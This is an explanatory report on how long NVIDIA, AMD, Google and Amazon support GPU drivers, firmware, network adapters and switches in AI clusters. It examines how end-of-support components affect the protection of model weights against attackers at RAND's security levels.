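# Vendor support lifetimes and end-of-life components in AI hardware fleets

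## Support dates, service lives and the machines that hold model weights

The support lifetime of a piece of computer equipment is the period in which its maker publishes fixes for it. An AI server contains parts from several makers, and each maker sets the support lifetime of its own part. The owner separately decides the server's service life, which is how long to keep it running. Owners commonly expect a service life of four to six years for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The support gap is the time a part stays in use after its maker has stopped fixing it. Flaws found during this gap usually go unfixed.

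The gap matters most on machines that hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The American policy research organisation RAND points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone who steals the weights needs little else to use the model. The thief needs enough computing power to run it, which costs far less than training it, and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. Most weights are stored on clusters, groups of servers joined by a fast network. Some have also been kept in less protected places. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, mentions researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expects that practice to fade.

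### What an intruder gains from each part of a server

The GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of accelerator) keeps the weights in its own memory while it computes with them, and they are unencrypted during the computation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, notes that this makes the computing cores an attractive target. An intruder who controlled a GPU's firmware, the software stored on a component that operates it at a level below the operating system, could read the part of the model stored on that GPU. Large models are spread across many GPUs, so the intruder would have to compromise several of them or intercept data on the links between them.

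The host processor runs the operating system and the GPU driver, and it usually loads the weights from storage into the GPUs. An intruder who controls the host can therefore copy the weights as they load. Chip makers offer a defence called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of a chip. Thiergart and colleagues report gaps in this defence. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs cannot enforce memory isolation or code checks without a protected area in the host processor, so an unfixed flaw in that processor's firmware could weaken the security of a GPU whose own firmware is up to date.

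The BMC (baseboard management controller) is a small computer beside the host, with its own firmware and network connection, that lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when the server is off. It does not normally hold weights, but it can typically restart the server, start it from a different disk image and install new firmware. An intruder who takes over the BMC gains the same abilities and can often use them to break into the host. Reinstalling the host's operating system does not remove the intruder's code from the BMC.

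The NIC (network interface card) connects the server to the network. In many AI clusters it reads and writes GPU memory directly, bypassing the host processor for speed. Someone who controls its firmware could read the data passing through it and, depending on the server's configuration, some of the server's memory. The switch connects the servers to one another. Someone who controls it can copy unencrypted traffic, redirect traffic, or open a path between networks that the operator meant to keep separate.

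NICs and switches also matter for exfiltration, because weights are large. According to RAND, the largest models take up terabytes. Copying out two terabytes would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second link and about six months over a one-megabit-per-second link. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that caps the outbound data rate of any network holding weights. If the cap depended on a switch's firmware, an intruder who controlled the switch might lift it.

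### The dates in a product's life

A vendor withdraws a product in stages. It announces the withdrawal, stops taking orders at end of sale, and later makes the last shipment. When routine software maintenance ends, the vendor stops fixing ordinary bugs but may still repair serious ones. At end of security support, it stops issuing fixes for newly found vulnerabilities. After end of service life, it provides no support, even under contract. The early stages can follow each other quickly. Cisco, which resold NVIDIA GPUs, announced the withdrawal of one on 19 October 2023, took the last orders a month later and set the last shipment for the following February (Cisco, 2023).

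This sequence is typical but not guaranteed. A vendor may still replace a broken switch under contract after its operating system stops receiving fixes. The dates also do not depend on when a customer bought the product. NVIDIA, for instance, normally services its hardware for five years after end of sale, so a customer who orders in the last month of sales gets a shorter period of service than one who ordered at launch.

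"End of life" causes the most confusion because vendors use it for different points in this sequence. NVIDIA alone uses it in at least three ways. NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines* for support customers uses it for the entire process of winding a product down, including End of Sales, the last date to order, and End of Service Life, the last day on which NVIDIA will honour a service contract. The *Glossary* for AI Enterprise, NVIDIA's paid software suite for data centres, uses it for the final state of a software release, which receives no maintenance of any kind. The glossary uses a separate term, End of Support, for the phase after a release's final update, when customers can still download old versions but NVIDIA no longer fixes them. NVIDIA's *Jetson Product Lifecycle*, which covers small modules for robots and other devices, promises an End of Life notice at least eight months before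 the last shipment. That use of the phrase concerns supply and doesn't specify how long fixes continue.

An inventory entry that reads "end of life: July 2026" could mean that the owner can no longer buy the part, or that it will get no more patches. The date that matters for the safety of model weights is the end of security support, which vendors do not always publish under that name.

### Four conditions of support

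At any moment a component is in one of four conditions. It is supported if the vendor fixes newly found vulnerabilities in reasonable time. NVIDIA similarly defines "supported" to mean that it will patch or upgrade components with bugs or security vulnerabilities, but it generally maintains only the latest version of its software and the one before. An owner can therefore have a supported product with an unsupported version installed on it. Upgrading fixes this if the rest of the system is compatible with the new version.

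A component is slowly supported if fixes still come, but late, rarely or only for critical flaws. NVIDIA's *Product Support Policy* for Run:ai, software that distributes jobs among GPUs, includes such a phase. NVIDIA fixes critical and important bugs for the first nine months after a major version is released, then only critical bugs for the next three months, after which it stops. The policy sorts bugs by the severity of the support ticket, so a dangerous security flaw might rank too low if it doesn't disrupt anyone's work.

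Some components are supported only under a paid contract. When Cisco withdrew its NVIDIA GPU, it promised continued support to customers with active, paid contracts. NVIDIA's limited warranty on network switches and adapters lasts one year and covers only the return and replacement of faulty hardware. The extended warranty sold for its ConnectX adapters also excludes software support. An NVIDIA AI Enterprise licence includes upgrades, maintenance and priority notice of security fixes. Owners without a contract can still get some fixes, because vendors post a good deal of firmware openly, but vendors are not obliged to provide them. Two companies with identical machines can therefore receive different support and fixes.

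The last condition, "unsupported", means that the manufacturer no longer monitors the device for defects and no longer updates it, according to *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Once a vendor stops monitoring, fewer flaws reach the public lists, so a short list of known vulnerabilities for an old product is weak evidence that the product is safe.

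A component can still be supported after its vendor stops supporting it. SA-22, a security control from the American standards institute NIST, requires an organisation to either replace such a component or arrange support from another source, in-house or external, according to the text reproduced in CSF Tools' *SA-22*. A cloud company with its own firmware engineers might be able to provide that support itself where a smaller operator could not. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *SA-22 Unsupported System Components* repeats NIST's exceptions for critical systems for which no newer technology exists and for systems so isolated that installing a replacement is not an option.

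### Several clocks in one cluster

A single chip can be in more than one of these conditions at once. One example is NVIDIA's V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. In November 2025 NVIDIA released version 8.0 of the infrastructure software in its AI Enterprise suite, with support for the V100. In May 2026 it withdrew that support for version 8.1 and retroactively for 8.0, according to its *End of Life Notices*. It kept supporting the chip on the long-term 7.x line. NVIDIA's *End of Life Branches* lists an older long-term line, 4.x, as ended in July 2026, along with R535, its driver branch (a numbered line of driver releases that gets fixes for a stated period). By August, whether a V100 had support under AI Enterprise therefore depended on which version its owner had installed. The May change applied to virtual machines' use of GPUs under AI Enterprise, and does not by itself show that ordinary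 V100 drivers had stopped receiving fixes.

In a cluster, the GPU driver, GPU firmware, host processor firmware, BMC, NIC and switch each have their own support period. A single switch can have separate support terms for its hardware and software. If a customer runs the open-source Linux operating system on an NVIDIA Ethernet switch, NVIDIA supports the hardware, but its engineers answer questions about the software only on a best-effort basis, with no promised response time. For equipment that other manufacturers build around its chips, NVIDIA refers customers to the manufacturer, which has its own support dates.

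The support schedules of different components also affect each other. NVIDIA releases its GPU driver, its cluster-management tools and Run:ai on staggered schedules and tells customers to check that the versions are compatible before deployment. An old part that works only with an old driver can hold back updates for everything that shares the driver.

According to RAND, different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the weights, and extra spending on securing one path does not make up for a gap in another. On that view, the support date that matters for a cluster is the earliest one among the parts that can reach the weights or help an intruder reach them. CISA describes nation-states using unsupported devices to get into modern, supported systems. However, its warning concerns edge devices, such as internet-facing firewalls and routers, which are much easier to reach than a NIC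 deep inside a cluster.

A fair objection to the weakest-part view follows from RAND's own recommendations. RAND calls for two independent layers of security against serious criminals and insiders, and eight against the most capable states, so that one failure does not expose the weights. Where the layers are independent, an unpatched BMC removes only one. But clusters are uniform. The same BMC firmware may run on thousands of servers, and the same administrators' network may reach all of them, so one flaw can remove the same layer everywhere at once. A part is relevant here if its failure opens a path to the weights or removes a layer the operator was counting on.

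### The attackers

Whether an old component is an acceptable risk depends on who might try to steal the weights. Most discussion uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. A system at the matching security level, SL1 to SL5, should withstand attacks of that capacity. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

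| Capacity | Roughly equivalent to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
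| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to model weights, and ageing equipment falls under the first, exploiting flaws that already have a patch. According to RAND, these flaws stay open because an owner is slow to update or the vendor no longer patches the product. Even SL1 calls for moderately frequent software updates, which an owner cannot install if the vendor has stopped making them.

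States at the top of the scale probably gain the least when vendor support ends. RAND expects capable actors to hold several unreported vulnerabilities at any time, and those work on fully patched machines too. OC2 and OC3 actors gain more, because a public flaw with no fix gives a small criminal group an opening it would otherwise have had to find or buy.

Later work builds on the 2024 scale, which nothing has replaced. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extend it to the protection of algorithmic know-how and rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to keep the two sets apart. Thiergart and colleagues turn the top level into detailed requirements, starting with those that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029; RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet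 achieve it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, argues for a national effort towards the same goal and warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. This affects the whole table because RAND measured capacity in human labour and money. If AI takes over part of the labour, a group with an OC3 budget could attempt work that in 2024 required an intelligence agency.

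## How long GPU makers fix drivers and firmware

A GPU's driver, the program the host processor uses to control it, runs with high privileges, so a flaw in an old driver matters even when the GPU's firmware is sound. Makers publish clearer end dates for drivers than for firmware, and NVIDIA publishes more of these dates than AMD, Google or Amazon.

### One-year and three-year branches

NVIDIA has organised its data-centre drivers into numbered branches since 2019. NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* describes three types. New feature branches appear about once a quarter, for customers who want to try new functions early, and have no stated period of support. Production branches appear twice a year and get bug fixes and security updates for up to one year. Long-term support branches get three years of support, and NVIDIA creates at least one for each generation of hardware.

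NVIDIA words its three-year promise for long-term branches more weakly, offering "bug updates and critical security updates, on a reasonable effort basis". A flaw that NVIDIA rates below critical might therefore be fixed on a production branch but not on a long-term one. The comparison table on the same page makes the promise less clear. It lists "critical security updates" for both types, and it gives long-term branches quarterly releases for only one year, although their support lasts three. The one-year figure may be a mistake, or it may mean that releases become less regular after the first year.

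NVIDIA uses firmer language about the same periods for customers who pay for AI Enterprise. Its *Infrastructure Layer Software* states that a supported branch has "committed resourcing" and receives security patches at the frequency set for its branch type. NVIDIA has continued to release updates. It released a driver for R580, the current long-term branch, on 15 June 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026) and had added a newer one by July.

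A driver branch tends to get its last fixes some weeks before its stated end of support. Under AI Enterprise, NVIDIA planned the final R550 release for January 2025 and ended support in April. For the long-term branch R535, the final release was due in May 2026 and support ended in July. A flaw found between the final release and the end of support stays unfixed on that branch unless NVIDIA makes an unplanned release, even though the branch still counts as supported.

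### Support for a branch and support for a chip

When a driver branch expires, the owner can restore support by installing a newer branch that still includes the chip. A chip therefore loses security support only when the last of the branches that include it expires. For example, AI Enterprise support for R570 ended in March 2026. An owner still running R570 on A100s, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU from 2020, could return to support the same day by installing R580.

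An owner who uses only production branches has to change branches at least four times in a five-year service life, while one who uses long-term branches may need to change only once. Both figures are minimums because they assume that the owner installs each branch on the day it is released. NVIDIA plans a three-month overlap between branches, and an operator with thousands of servers may need all three months for testing.

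Old firmware can block a driver upgrade. The June 2026 R580 driver fails to start on some GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, if their VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU, is too old. NVIDIA tells owners to update the VBIOS before they install the driver.

Support for driver branches ends quickly enough that an inventory goes out of date within months. NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* covers four branches. Support for R535 ended in June 2026, and support for the new feature branch R610 ended in August. The production branch R595 is supported until March 2027, and R580 has the latest end date of the four.

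### R580 and the end of three generations

Once NVIDIA drops a chip, operators can no longer get fixes for it by moving to a newer driver branch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to axe Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* reports an NVIDIA notice that R580 is the last branch to support the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. These include data-centre chips such as the M40, P100 and V100, which the June 2026 driver still supports.

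NVIDIA ended support for an earlier generation, Kepler, in much the same way, with R470 as its last driver branch. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA gave notice in 2021 and released some security patches afterward. NVIDIA maintained R470 under AI Enterprise until September 2024.

Sources differ on when support for R580 ends. NVIDIA's table for data-centre drivers lists June 2028, and its AI Enterprise table lists July 2028. A mailing-list post, *It looks like Nvidia has 3 types of driver branches*, gives August 2028. For consumer cards of the same generations, BGR's *Why Nvidia Discontinued Support For Some Of The Most Popular Graphics Cards* reports quarterly security updates until October 2028. June 2028 is the date to plan by for a cluster, because it is the earliest and is NVIDIA's own date for the data-centre driver. The one-month difference between NVIDIA's two tables is probably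 due to bookkeeping, because R535 shows the same difference.

V100 owners are already worse off than the 2028 date suggests. An A100 owner who wants more than "reasonable effort" can choose a production branch, but the V100 has no newer branch to move to, so it depends on the long-term support terms for the rest of its supported life. If NVIDIA followed its wording strictly and fixed only critical flaws, the V100 would count as slowly supported. The steady releases in 2026 suggest that this has not happened.

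### Dates for individual chips

NVIDIA publishes end dates by chip for its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU. The dates below come from NVIDIA's April 2026 table. The last column shows the time from the final shipment to the end of maintenance, which is roughly how long the last buyers got support.

| GPU | Generation | Last shipped | Maintenance ends | Time between |
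|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6 | Maxwell | Dec 2018 | Jul 2026 | 7 years 7 months |
| M60 | Maxwell | Mar 2020 | Jul 2026 | 6 years 4 months |
| M10 | Maxwell | Nov 2022 | Jul 2028 | 5 years 8 months |
| P4 | Pascal | Mar 2019 | Jul 2026 | 7 years 4 months |
| P100 | Pascal | Apr 2019 | Jul 2026 | 7 years 3 months |
| P40 | Pascal | Apr 2021 | Jul 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| P6 | Pascal | Aug 2021 | Jul 2026 | 4 years 11 months |
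| V100 SXM2 16 GB | Volta | Jun 2020 | Jul 2028 | 8 years 1 month |
| V100 SXM2 32 GB | Volta | Jun 2021 | Jul 2028 | 7 years 1 month |
| V100S PCIe | Volta | Jan 2022 | Jul 2028 | 6 years 6 months |
| Quadro RTX 6000 and 8000 | Turing | May 2022 | Jul 2028 | 6 years 2 months |
| T4 | Turing | Dec 2024 | Not set | Unknown |
| A40 | Ampere | Dec 2024 | Not set | Unknown |

Only the P6 falls short of five years. The periods vary widely because NVIDIA ends maintenance by software branch, regardless of a chip's age. The M6 left the market two years and eight months before the P6, yet both lost support in the same month, when release 16 of the virtual GPU software ended. Support for the V100 ends with release 19, which uses the R580 driver. NVIDIA's *What's New in Virtual GPU Software R580 for All Supported Hypervisors* confirms that release 19 is the last for the V100 and the M10.

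Buyers often could not have known these dates. In February 2025, more than two years after the last M10 shipped, NVIDIA still listed the end of its maintenance as "TBD". NVIDIA does set the length of a middle phase, called extended support, in advance. For every chip in the table that has stopped shipping, this phase ends exactly three years after the last shipment. Buyers of the final units could therefore count on those three years, though support might last longer.

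The table covers only virtual GPU software. Maintenance for the P100 under that software ended in July 2026, but the ordinary R580 driver still includes the card and is supported until June 2028. A P100 shared by virtual machines can therefore be out of support while an identical card that isn't shared is still covered. According to NVIDIA, owners also need an active subscription to get the virtual GPU fixes. Pascal owners with a subscription were still receiving security updates in NVIDIA's release 16.14, late in the branch's life.

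### The A100, the H100 and their successors

The table omits the chips that matter most for large AI models. NVIDIA removed compute-only GPUs from its virtual GPU software at release 16.0 and now supports them through AI Enterprise. It publishes end dates for AI Enterprise branches but not for these chips. NVIDIA's support matrix for version 7.5 lists A100, H100, H200 and B200 systems under the R580 branch, which ends in July 2028. The newer 8.x branch also covers them.

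The latest published support date for any of these chips is the middle of 2028, though support will almost certainly last longer. That date covers eight years for an A100 from 2020, four for an H100 installed in 2024, and only two for a B200 installed in mid-2026. None of these documents gives a date that covers a six-year service life for new equipment.

The V100 came out in 2017, and support for its last driver branch ends in 2028, eleven years later. If NVIDIA supports its later GPUs for as long, support will end in roughly 2031 for the A100 and 2033 for the H100, which came out in 2022. This estimate is fairly cautious, because NVIDIA dropped Volta together with two older generations, which had longer support.

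NVIDIA's branch rules allow a second estimate. The company names a new long-term branch at least every two years. R580's three years of support began around mid-2025, so its successor should arrive by about mid-2027 and be supported until about mid-2030. If that branch includes the A100, the chip will have had ten years of driver fixes by then. Both estimates assume that NVIDIA will keep supporting old chips as it has so far, which it hasn't promised to do. It now has more generations in service at once and might prefer to drop some sooner.

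NVIDIA may drop a newer card while still supporting an older one. In May 2026, it removed the V100 and five workstation-class cards from the 8.x line's virtual machine support. One of the five was the RTX 4000 SFF Ada, which is two generations newer than the T4, a data-centre card that NVIDIA kept. This suggests that a card's intended market matters more than its age. If so, that favours the A100 and H100, which NVIDIA sells for data centres.

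A GPU's support contract can end before its driver updates do. Cisco notes that each H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL comes with a five-year NVIDIA subscription that includes AI Enterprise. A subscription that began in 2023 runs out in 2028, when the chip will probably still be getting drivers. NVIDIA has no obligation under its Enterprise Support Policy to support a version after the service term, or to renew support that it no longer offers.

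### Firmware fixes and the DGX A100

NVIDIA's lifecycle pages for drivers and AI Enterprise give no end date for GPU firmware, so how long NVIDIA supports it has to be inferred from the updates themselves. A recent one is NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 26.2.1*, a January 2026 package with firmware for nearly every part of the DGX A100, NVIDIA's own server with eight A100s.

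The package contains new firmware for two components. The BMC update addresses eleven potential vulnerabilities reported by AMI, a firmware supplier. The update to the system BIOS, which starts the host processor, addresses six reported by AMD, the processor's maker. The rest of the package is unchanged, including the VBIOS of the A100s and the firmware for the switches that connect the GPUs, the drives and the power supplies.

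So NVIDIA was still fixing this server more than five years after it came out, but the fixes were late. Each flaw has a CVE number, a public identifier that includes the year it was reserved. Nine of the eleven BMC flaws have numbers from 2021 or 2022, three to five years before this package addressed them. NVIDIA calls them "potential" vulnerabilities and does not say whether an attacker could reach them on a DGX A100, so some may have been harmless there. Still, an attacker could have read about them for years while the server's owner had no NVIDIA package listing a fix. By the four conditions of support, the DGX A100's BMC looks slowly supported.

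The unchanged VBIOS is harder to interpret. It may mean that nobody found a flaw worth fixing or that NVIDIA has stopped looking, and nothing in the package shows which.

Installing the update takes about 46 minutes per server. The operator has to stop all GPU activity first, and a heavy workload during the update can leave a component unusable. NVIDIA gives installation times from two earlier packages, 24.11.1 and 25.5.4. If those numbers are dates, as they appear to be, the packages come six to nine months apart, compared with three months for drivers. The package is for NVIDIA's own server and does not cover A100s in other manufacturers' machines.

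### AMD's Instinct chips

AMD's Instinct GPUs compete with NVIDIA's data-centre chips, and ROCm is the software that AI programs use to run on them. AMD supports GPUs across a similar range of ages to NVIDIA but publishes less about when support will stop. The *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) covers every Instinct series from the MI100, released in 2020, to the MI350. For each series it lists the operating systems, drivers and firmware versions that work together, but it gives no dates for the end of support.

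AMD was at least still working on support for the MI100 late in the chip's life. In October 2025 it extended that support to another version of SUSE's Linux, according to its *ROCm 7.1.0 release notes* (2025). This doesn't guarantee security fixes, but companies seldom do compatibility work for a chip they are about to stop supporting.

Earlier Instinct chips received worse support. AMD deprecated the MI25 and supported it only on the ROCm 4.5 branch until November 2022, although ServeTheHome says the driver itself still supported the chip. AMD reduced support for the MI50 in 2023. Phoronix's *AMD ROCm 5.6 Released With A Focus On Improving AI* says the chip would enter maintenance mode, with no new features or optimisations from ROCm 5.7 on. TechPowerUp's *AMD "Vega" Architecture Gets No More ROCm Updates After Release 5.6* (2023) treats the same notice as the end of maintenance. The difference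 matters for security because a chip in maintenance mode can still get fixes. A developer cited by TechPowerUp objected that the MI50's architecture was barely five years old and that the card was still on sale.

Full ROCm support ended almost immediately for anyone who bought an MI50 in its last months on sale. NVIDIA's table shows no cutoff as abrupt. AMD may now support its GPUs for longer, as the MI100's six years suggest, but its documents commit it to less than NVIDIA's do.

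### Chips whose operator sets the date

Google and Amazon rent out accelerators they designed themselves, so they decide how long to fix the drivers and firmware. They can keep patching an old chip for as long as they assign engineers to it. Customers and outside researchers see only what the companies choose to publish.

Google publishes very little about how long it fixes drivers and firmware for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* record the general release of the third generation in January 2019 and of TPU7x, from the seventh generation, in March 2026. The notes between those dates contain no retirement date for any generation and no list of firmware fixes, so a customer can't tell from them whether a TPU from 2019 is well maintained, slowly maintained, or already retired.

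Amazon's first Inferentia chip, which customers rent in Inf1 servers, works only with versions of Amazon's Neuron driver up to 2.24. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, first announced 2.21 as the last version and later corrected it. AWS promises "regular security patches" for version 2.24 but gives no end date. *Neuron no longer supports Inf1 virtual environments and AMIs* (2025) announced the end of support for the ready-made machine images that Inf1 customers use and referred them to Neuron 2.26.1 or earlier. An Inf1 customer can therefore have a patched driver while the software that runs on it no longer gets updates. V100s on R580 are in a similar position, but their owners know when the fixes will stop.

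Cloud providers can also retire other companies' chips, and Google does so early. Google Cloud gave customers a year's notice for each of the following NVIDIA GPUs:

- The K80, a Kepler chip, shut down in May 2024, four months before R470 ended.
- The P100 had a shutdown date of 15 September 2026, 21 months before the end of R580.
- The P4 and T4 will follow on 1 August 2027. R580 will still cover the P4 then, and NVIDIA has set no final date for the T4.

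Google Cloud warns that it will shut down any T4 machines still running on that date, so customers cannot stay on them. Renting these chips from Google therefore removes the risk of running a GPU after its driver support ends. The V100, whose drivers end in June 2028, is not yet on Google's list. The shutdowns apply to customers' access and do not show what Google does with the hardware afterwards.

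### Whether the GPU loses support first

NVIDIA's driver support for its main data-centre chips will probably not end before operators retire them. NVIDIA will support the V100's drivers for eleven years from its release, and the A100's are already covered until its eighth year. Someone who bought either chip early and kept it for six years would retire it while NVIDIA was still fixing its driver. The risk of losing support first is greater for late buyers, for small cards such as the P6, for owners of AMD's older Instinct chips, and for anyone who keeps a GPU well past six years, as some operators do.

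The driver branch installed on a GPU is much more likely to lose support during the GPU's service life than the GPU itself. A production branch is supported for a year, so a cluster whose drivers are never upgraded loses driver support within two years of installation, regardless of the age of its GPUs. Restoring support requires an upgrade and some downtime, but no new hardware. To catch this problem, an inventory needs to record the installed branch and its end date as well as the GPU model.

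In the DGX A100, the BMC is more concerning than the GPU driver. Fixes for the BMC came years after the flaws were public, and owners could not have gotten them sooner by choosing a different branch.

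## How long network adapters and switches are supported

Clusters built around NVIDIA's GPUs usually also contain its ConnectX network adapters, and often its switches. Many use InfiniBand, a fast type of network that first spread in supercomputing, instead of Ethernet. NVIDIA supports a GPU until it drops the chip's generation from new driver branches, but it counts the remaining support for an adapter or switch from the date it stops selling the product.

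### Five years from end of sale

NVIDIA typically services its own products for five years after end of sale, "unless noted otherwise", so late buyers get less service than early ones. If NVIDIA sells an adapter for four years, a customer who buys at launch gets nine years of service and one who buys in the last week gets five. The last buyer may get a little less, because the adapter may arrive months after the order. Early buyers can't know when service will end, because NVIDIA hasn't yet decided when to stop selling the adapter.

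Service includes technical help and replacement parts as well as software, and NVIDIA does not specifically promise five years of security fixes. Owners should expect no new firmware after the five-year mark, and fixes may stop sooner.

### The ConnectX-4 card that missed an update

A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Latest Firmware for ConnectX-4 MCX455A-ECAT*, shows the limit applied to firmware. The ConnectX-4 VPI adapter, which works with either InfiniBand or Ethernet, came in six variants. An owner of one variant, the MCX455A-ECAT, noticed that NVIDIA's archived firmware releases covered all six, but the latest release, from the previous September, covered only the other five. The owner asked whether this was an oversight.

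A respondent called Suo answered that the card had an earlier end-of-life date, which was 1 September 2020 for the MCX455A-ECAT and 28 February 2021 for the other variants. Suo wrote that NVIDIA's policy is to end service five years after a card's end-of-life date.

Service for the MCX455A-ECAT therefore ended on 1 September 2025, and for its sister models on 28 February 2026. The thread is undated, but the explanation makes sense only if the firmware came out between those dates, probably in September 2025. The owner had missed the cutoff by less than a month. Five years earlier, NVIDIA had withdrawn the MCX455A-ECAT six months before its nearly identical sister model, so only the sister model got the update.

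This could leave the owner worse off than if NVIDIA had released nothing. The six variants belong to one family, so a flaw in one may well exist in the others. If the September release fixed a security flaw, an attacker could compare the old and new firmware to find the flaw, then try to exploit it on the card that got no fix. Suo's reply doesn't mention what the release fixed, so the danger is only potential. Still, an inventory should record an adapter's full part number, because "ConnectX-4" covers cards with different end dates.

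### The 2022 notice for ConnectX-5

In April 2022 NVIDIA announced that it would withdraw eight ConnectX-5 VPI adapters, along with its EDR InfiniBand switches, which run at 100 gigabits per second. NVIDIA's *EOL notice for Mellanox ConnectX-5 VPI host channel adapters* (2022) set the last order for 30 April 2023 and the last shipment for 31 October 2023. It gives no other milestones, such as an end date for service or security fixes, but it lists 16.32.1010 as the "last supported firmware version" for each adapter.

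Applying the five-year norm to the last order date gives 30 April 2028 as the end of service. That date is an inference, and NVIDIA may have agreed different terms with particular customers. If it is right, an adapter shipped on the last possible day would be supported for four and a half years. In a server kept for six years, it would be unsupported for the last 18 months.

NVIDIA kept releasing ConnectX-5 firmware after it sent the notice, although the phrase "last supported firmware version" suggests that fixes had already ended by then. It began a newer line, 16.35, in October 2022 (NVIDIA, 2022) and released version 16.35.8008 in March 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). These releases are for ConnectX-5 adapters in general, and the family includes Ethernet-only cards that NVIDIA did not withdraw in this notice, so the newer firmware might conceivably be for those cards alone.

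The evidence is clearer for a ConnectX-6 card, the MCX653106A-EFAT. NVIDIA took the last orders for it in October 2021 and listed 20.29.1016 as its last supported firmware, but NVIDIA (2025) still listed the card as compatible with version 20.35.4554, released in June. "Last supported" therefore seems to mean the latest version when the notice was written. By the five-year norm, service for this card ended in October 2026, so its owners should now check each new release for the part number, as the ConnectX-4 owner did.

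A new firmware version number doesn't prove that NVIDIA fixed anything. NVIDIA (2025) listed no bug fixes in the ConnectX-5 firmware it released that September. In May 2026, NVIDIA gave the firmware for BlueField-3, an adapter with its own processors, a new version number without changing the contents, to keep its numbering aligned with that of the ConnectX cards. In the same release notes, NVIDIA recommended the upgrade for its "security hardening enhancements". Owners could not easily tell from these notes which version had fixed which flaw.

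### Long-term firmware

NVIDIA maintains long-term branches of its networking software, as it does for its GPU drivers. It provides each branch with bug fixes and security patches for "up to three years", but it has exceeded that maximum at least once. The March 2026 firmware for ConnectX-5 belongs to the 2022 branch, which was then about three years and four months old.

Updates become less frequent as a branch ages. NVIDIA started the 2023 branch in October of that year and updated it three times in the first eight months. The next three updates came six or seven months apart, in December 2024, June 2025 and January 2026. Some components were updated less often than the branch itself. ConnectX-7 adapters got new firmware in all six updates, but the BMCs built into BlueField adapters got it in only one. A component that depends on an old branch may therefore get infrequent updates well before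 the three years are up.

NVIDIA drops products from one firmware branch to the next. The 2023 branch covers the original ConnectX-6, though only for InfiniBand. The 2025 branch covers three later variants (the ConnectX-6 Dx, Lx and DE), the ConnectX-7 and the ConnectX-8, but not the original ConnectX-6 or the ConnectX-5. The newest long-term branch for the original ConnectX-6 is the 2024 branch, on which NVIDIA (2026) released firmware in February. The 2023 and 2025 branches both began in October. If the 2024 branch did too, its three years of support will end around October 2027.

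Drivers for network adapters have separate cutoffs from firmware. NVIDIA dropped the ConnectX-3, ConnectX-3 Pro and Connect-IB from its Linux driver package in version 5.1 and referred their owners to an older long-term branch, 4.9. A newer package still supported every generation from ConnectX-4 to ConnectX-7 in June 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). The ConnectX-4 owner on the forum could therefore have had a maintained driver even though NVIDIA had stopped updating the card's firmware. A server with both a ConnectX-3 and a ConnectX-7 has a different problem, because the 4.9 branch predates the ConnectX-7 and the newer packages exclude the ConnectX-3. An older server can also prevent an adapter from using recent firmware, which needs a new Secure Boot certificate on the host.

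### The hardware, chip firmware and operating system of a switch

A switch has a main chip that forwards data, firmware that controls the chip, and usually a network operating system through which administrators configure the switch. NVIDIA maintains all of these for its InfiniBand switches. Some models are "unmanaged", which means they have no operating system and administrators control them from elsewhere on the network. NVIDIA limits software support for those models to the firmware. On its newest InfiniBand switches, which run at 800 gigabits per second, NVIDIA includes the chip's firmware in the operating system, so one update covers both.

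An Ethernet switch's hardware and operating system may come from different organisations. SONiC is an open-source network operating system that Microsoft started and several large cloud companies use. When a customer runs it on an NVIDIA switch, NVIDIA supports the hardware but helps with the software only where SONiC connects to that hardware. If researchers find a flaw elsewhere in the community version, the customer has to wait for SONiC's contributors to fix it or have its own engineers fix it, which a small operator may be unable to do.

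Cumulus Linux shows what can happen when the makers of a switch's operating system and its chip are competitors. Cumulus Networks sold the system for switches from many manufacturers, and a large share of those switches used Broadcom chips. In 2020, NVIDIA, which sells rival switch chips, bought the company. According to STORDIS's *Back2Open IP Infusion Brochure 2021* (2021), Broadcom then withdrew access to its chip documentation, and version 4.3 became the last to support Broadcom chips. STORDIS was advertising a replacement for Cumulus Linux, so it had reason to make the situation look bad.

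NVIDIA's documents, however, are consistent with this account. *What's New*, the release notes for Cumulus Linux 4.3, lists switches from Dell, Edgecore and Facebook with older Broadcom chips that the version does not support. Their owners had to stay on version 3.7 until its end of life. NVIDIA also began to withdraw longer support contracts. *EOL notice of 5 years Cumulus Linux Support Service* (2021) announces the end of the five-year plan for Cumulus Express, the switches sold under Cumulus's own brand. NVIDIA set December 2025 as the end of support for Broadcom-based switches in general.

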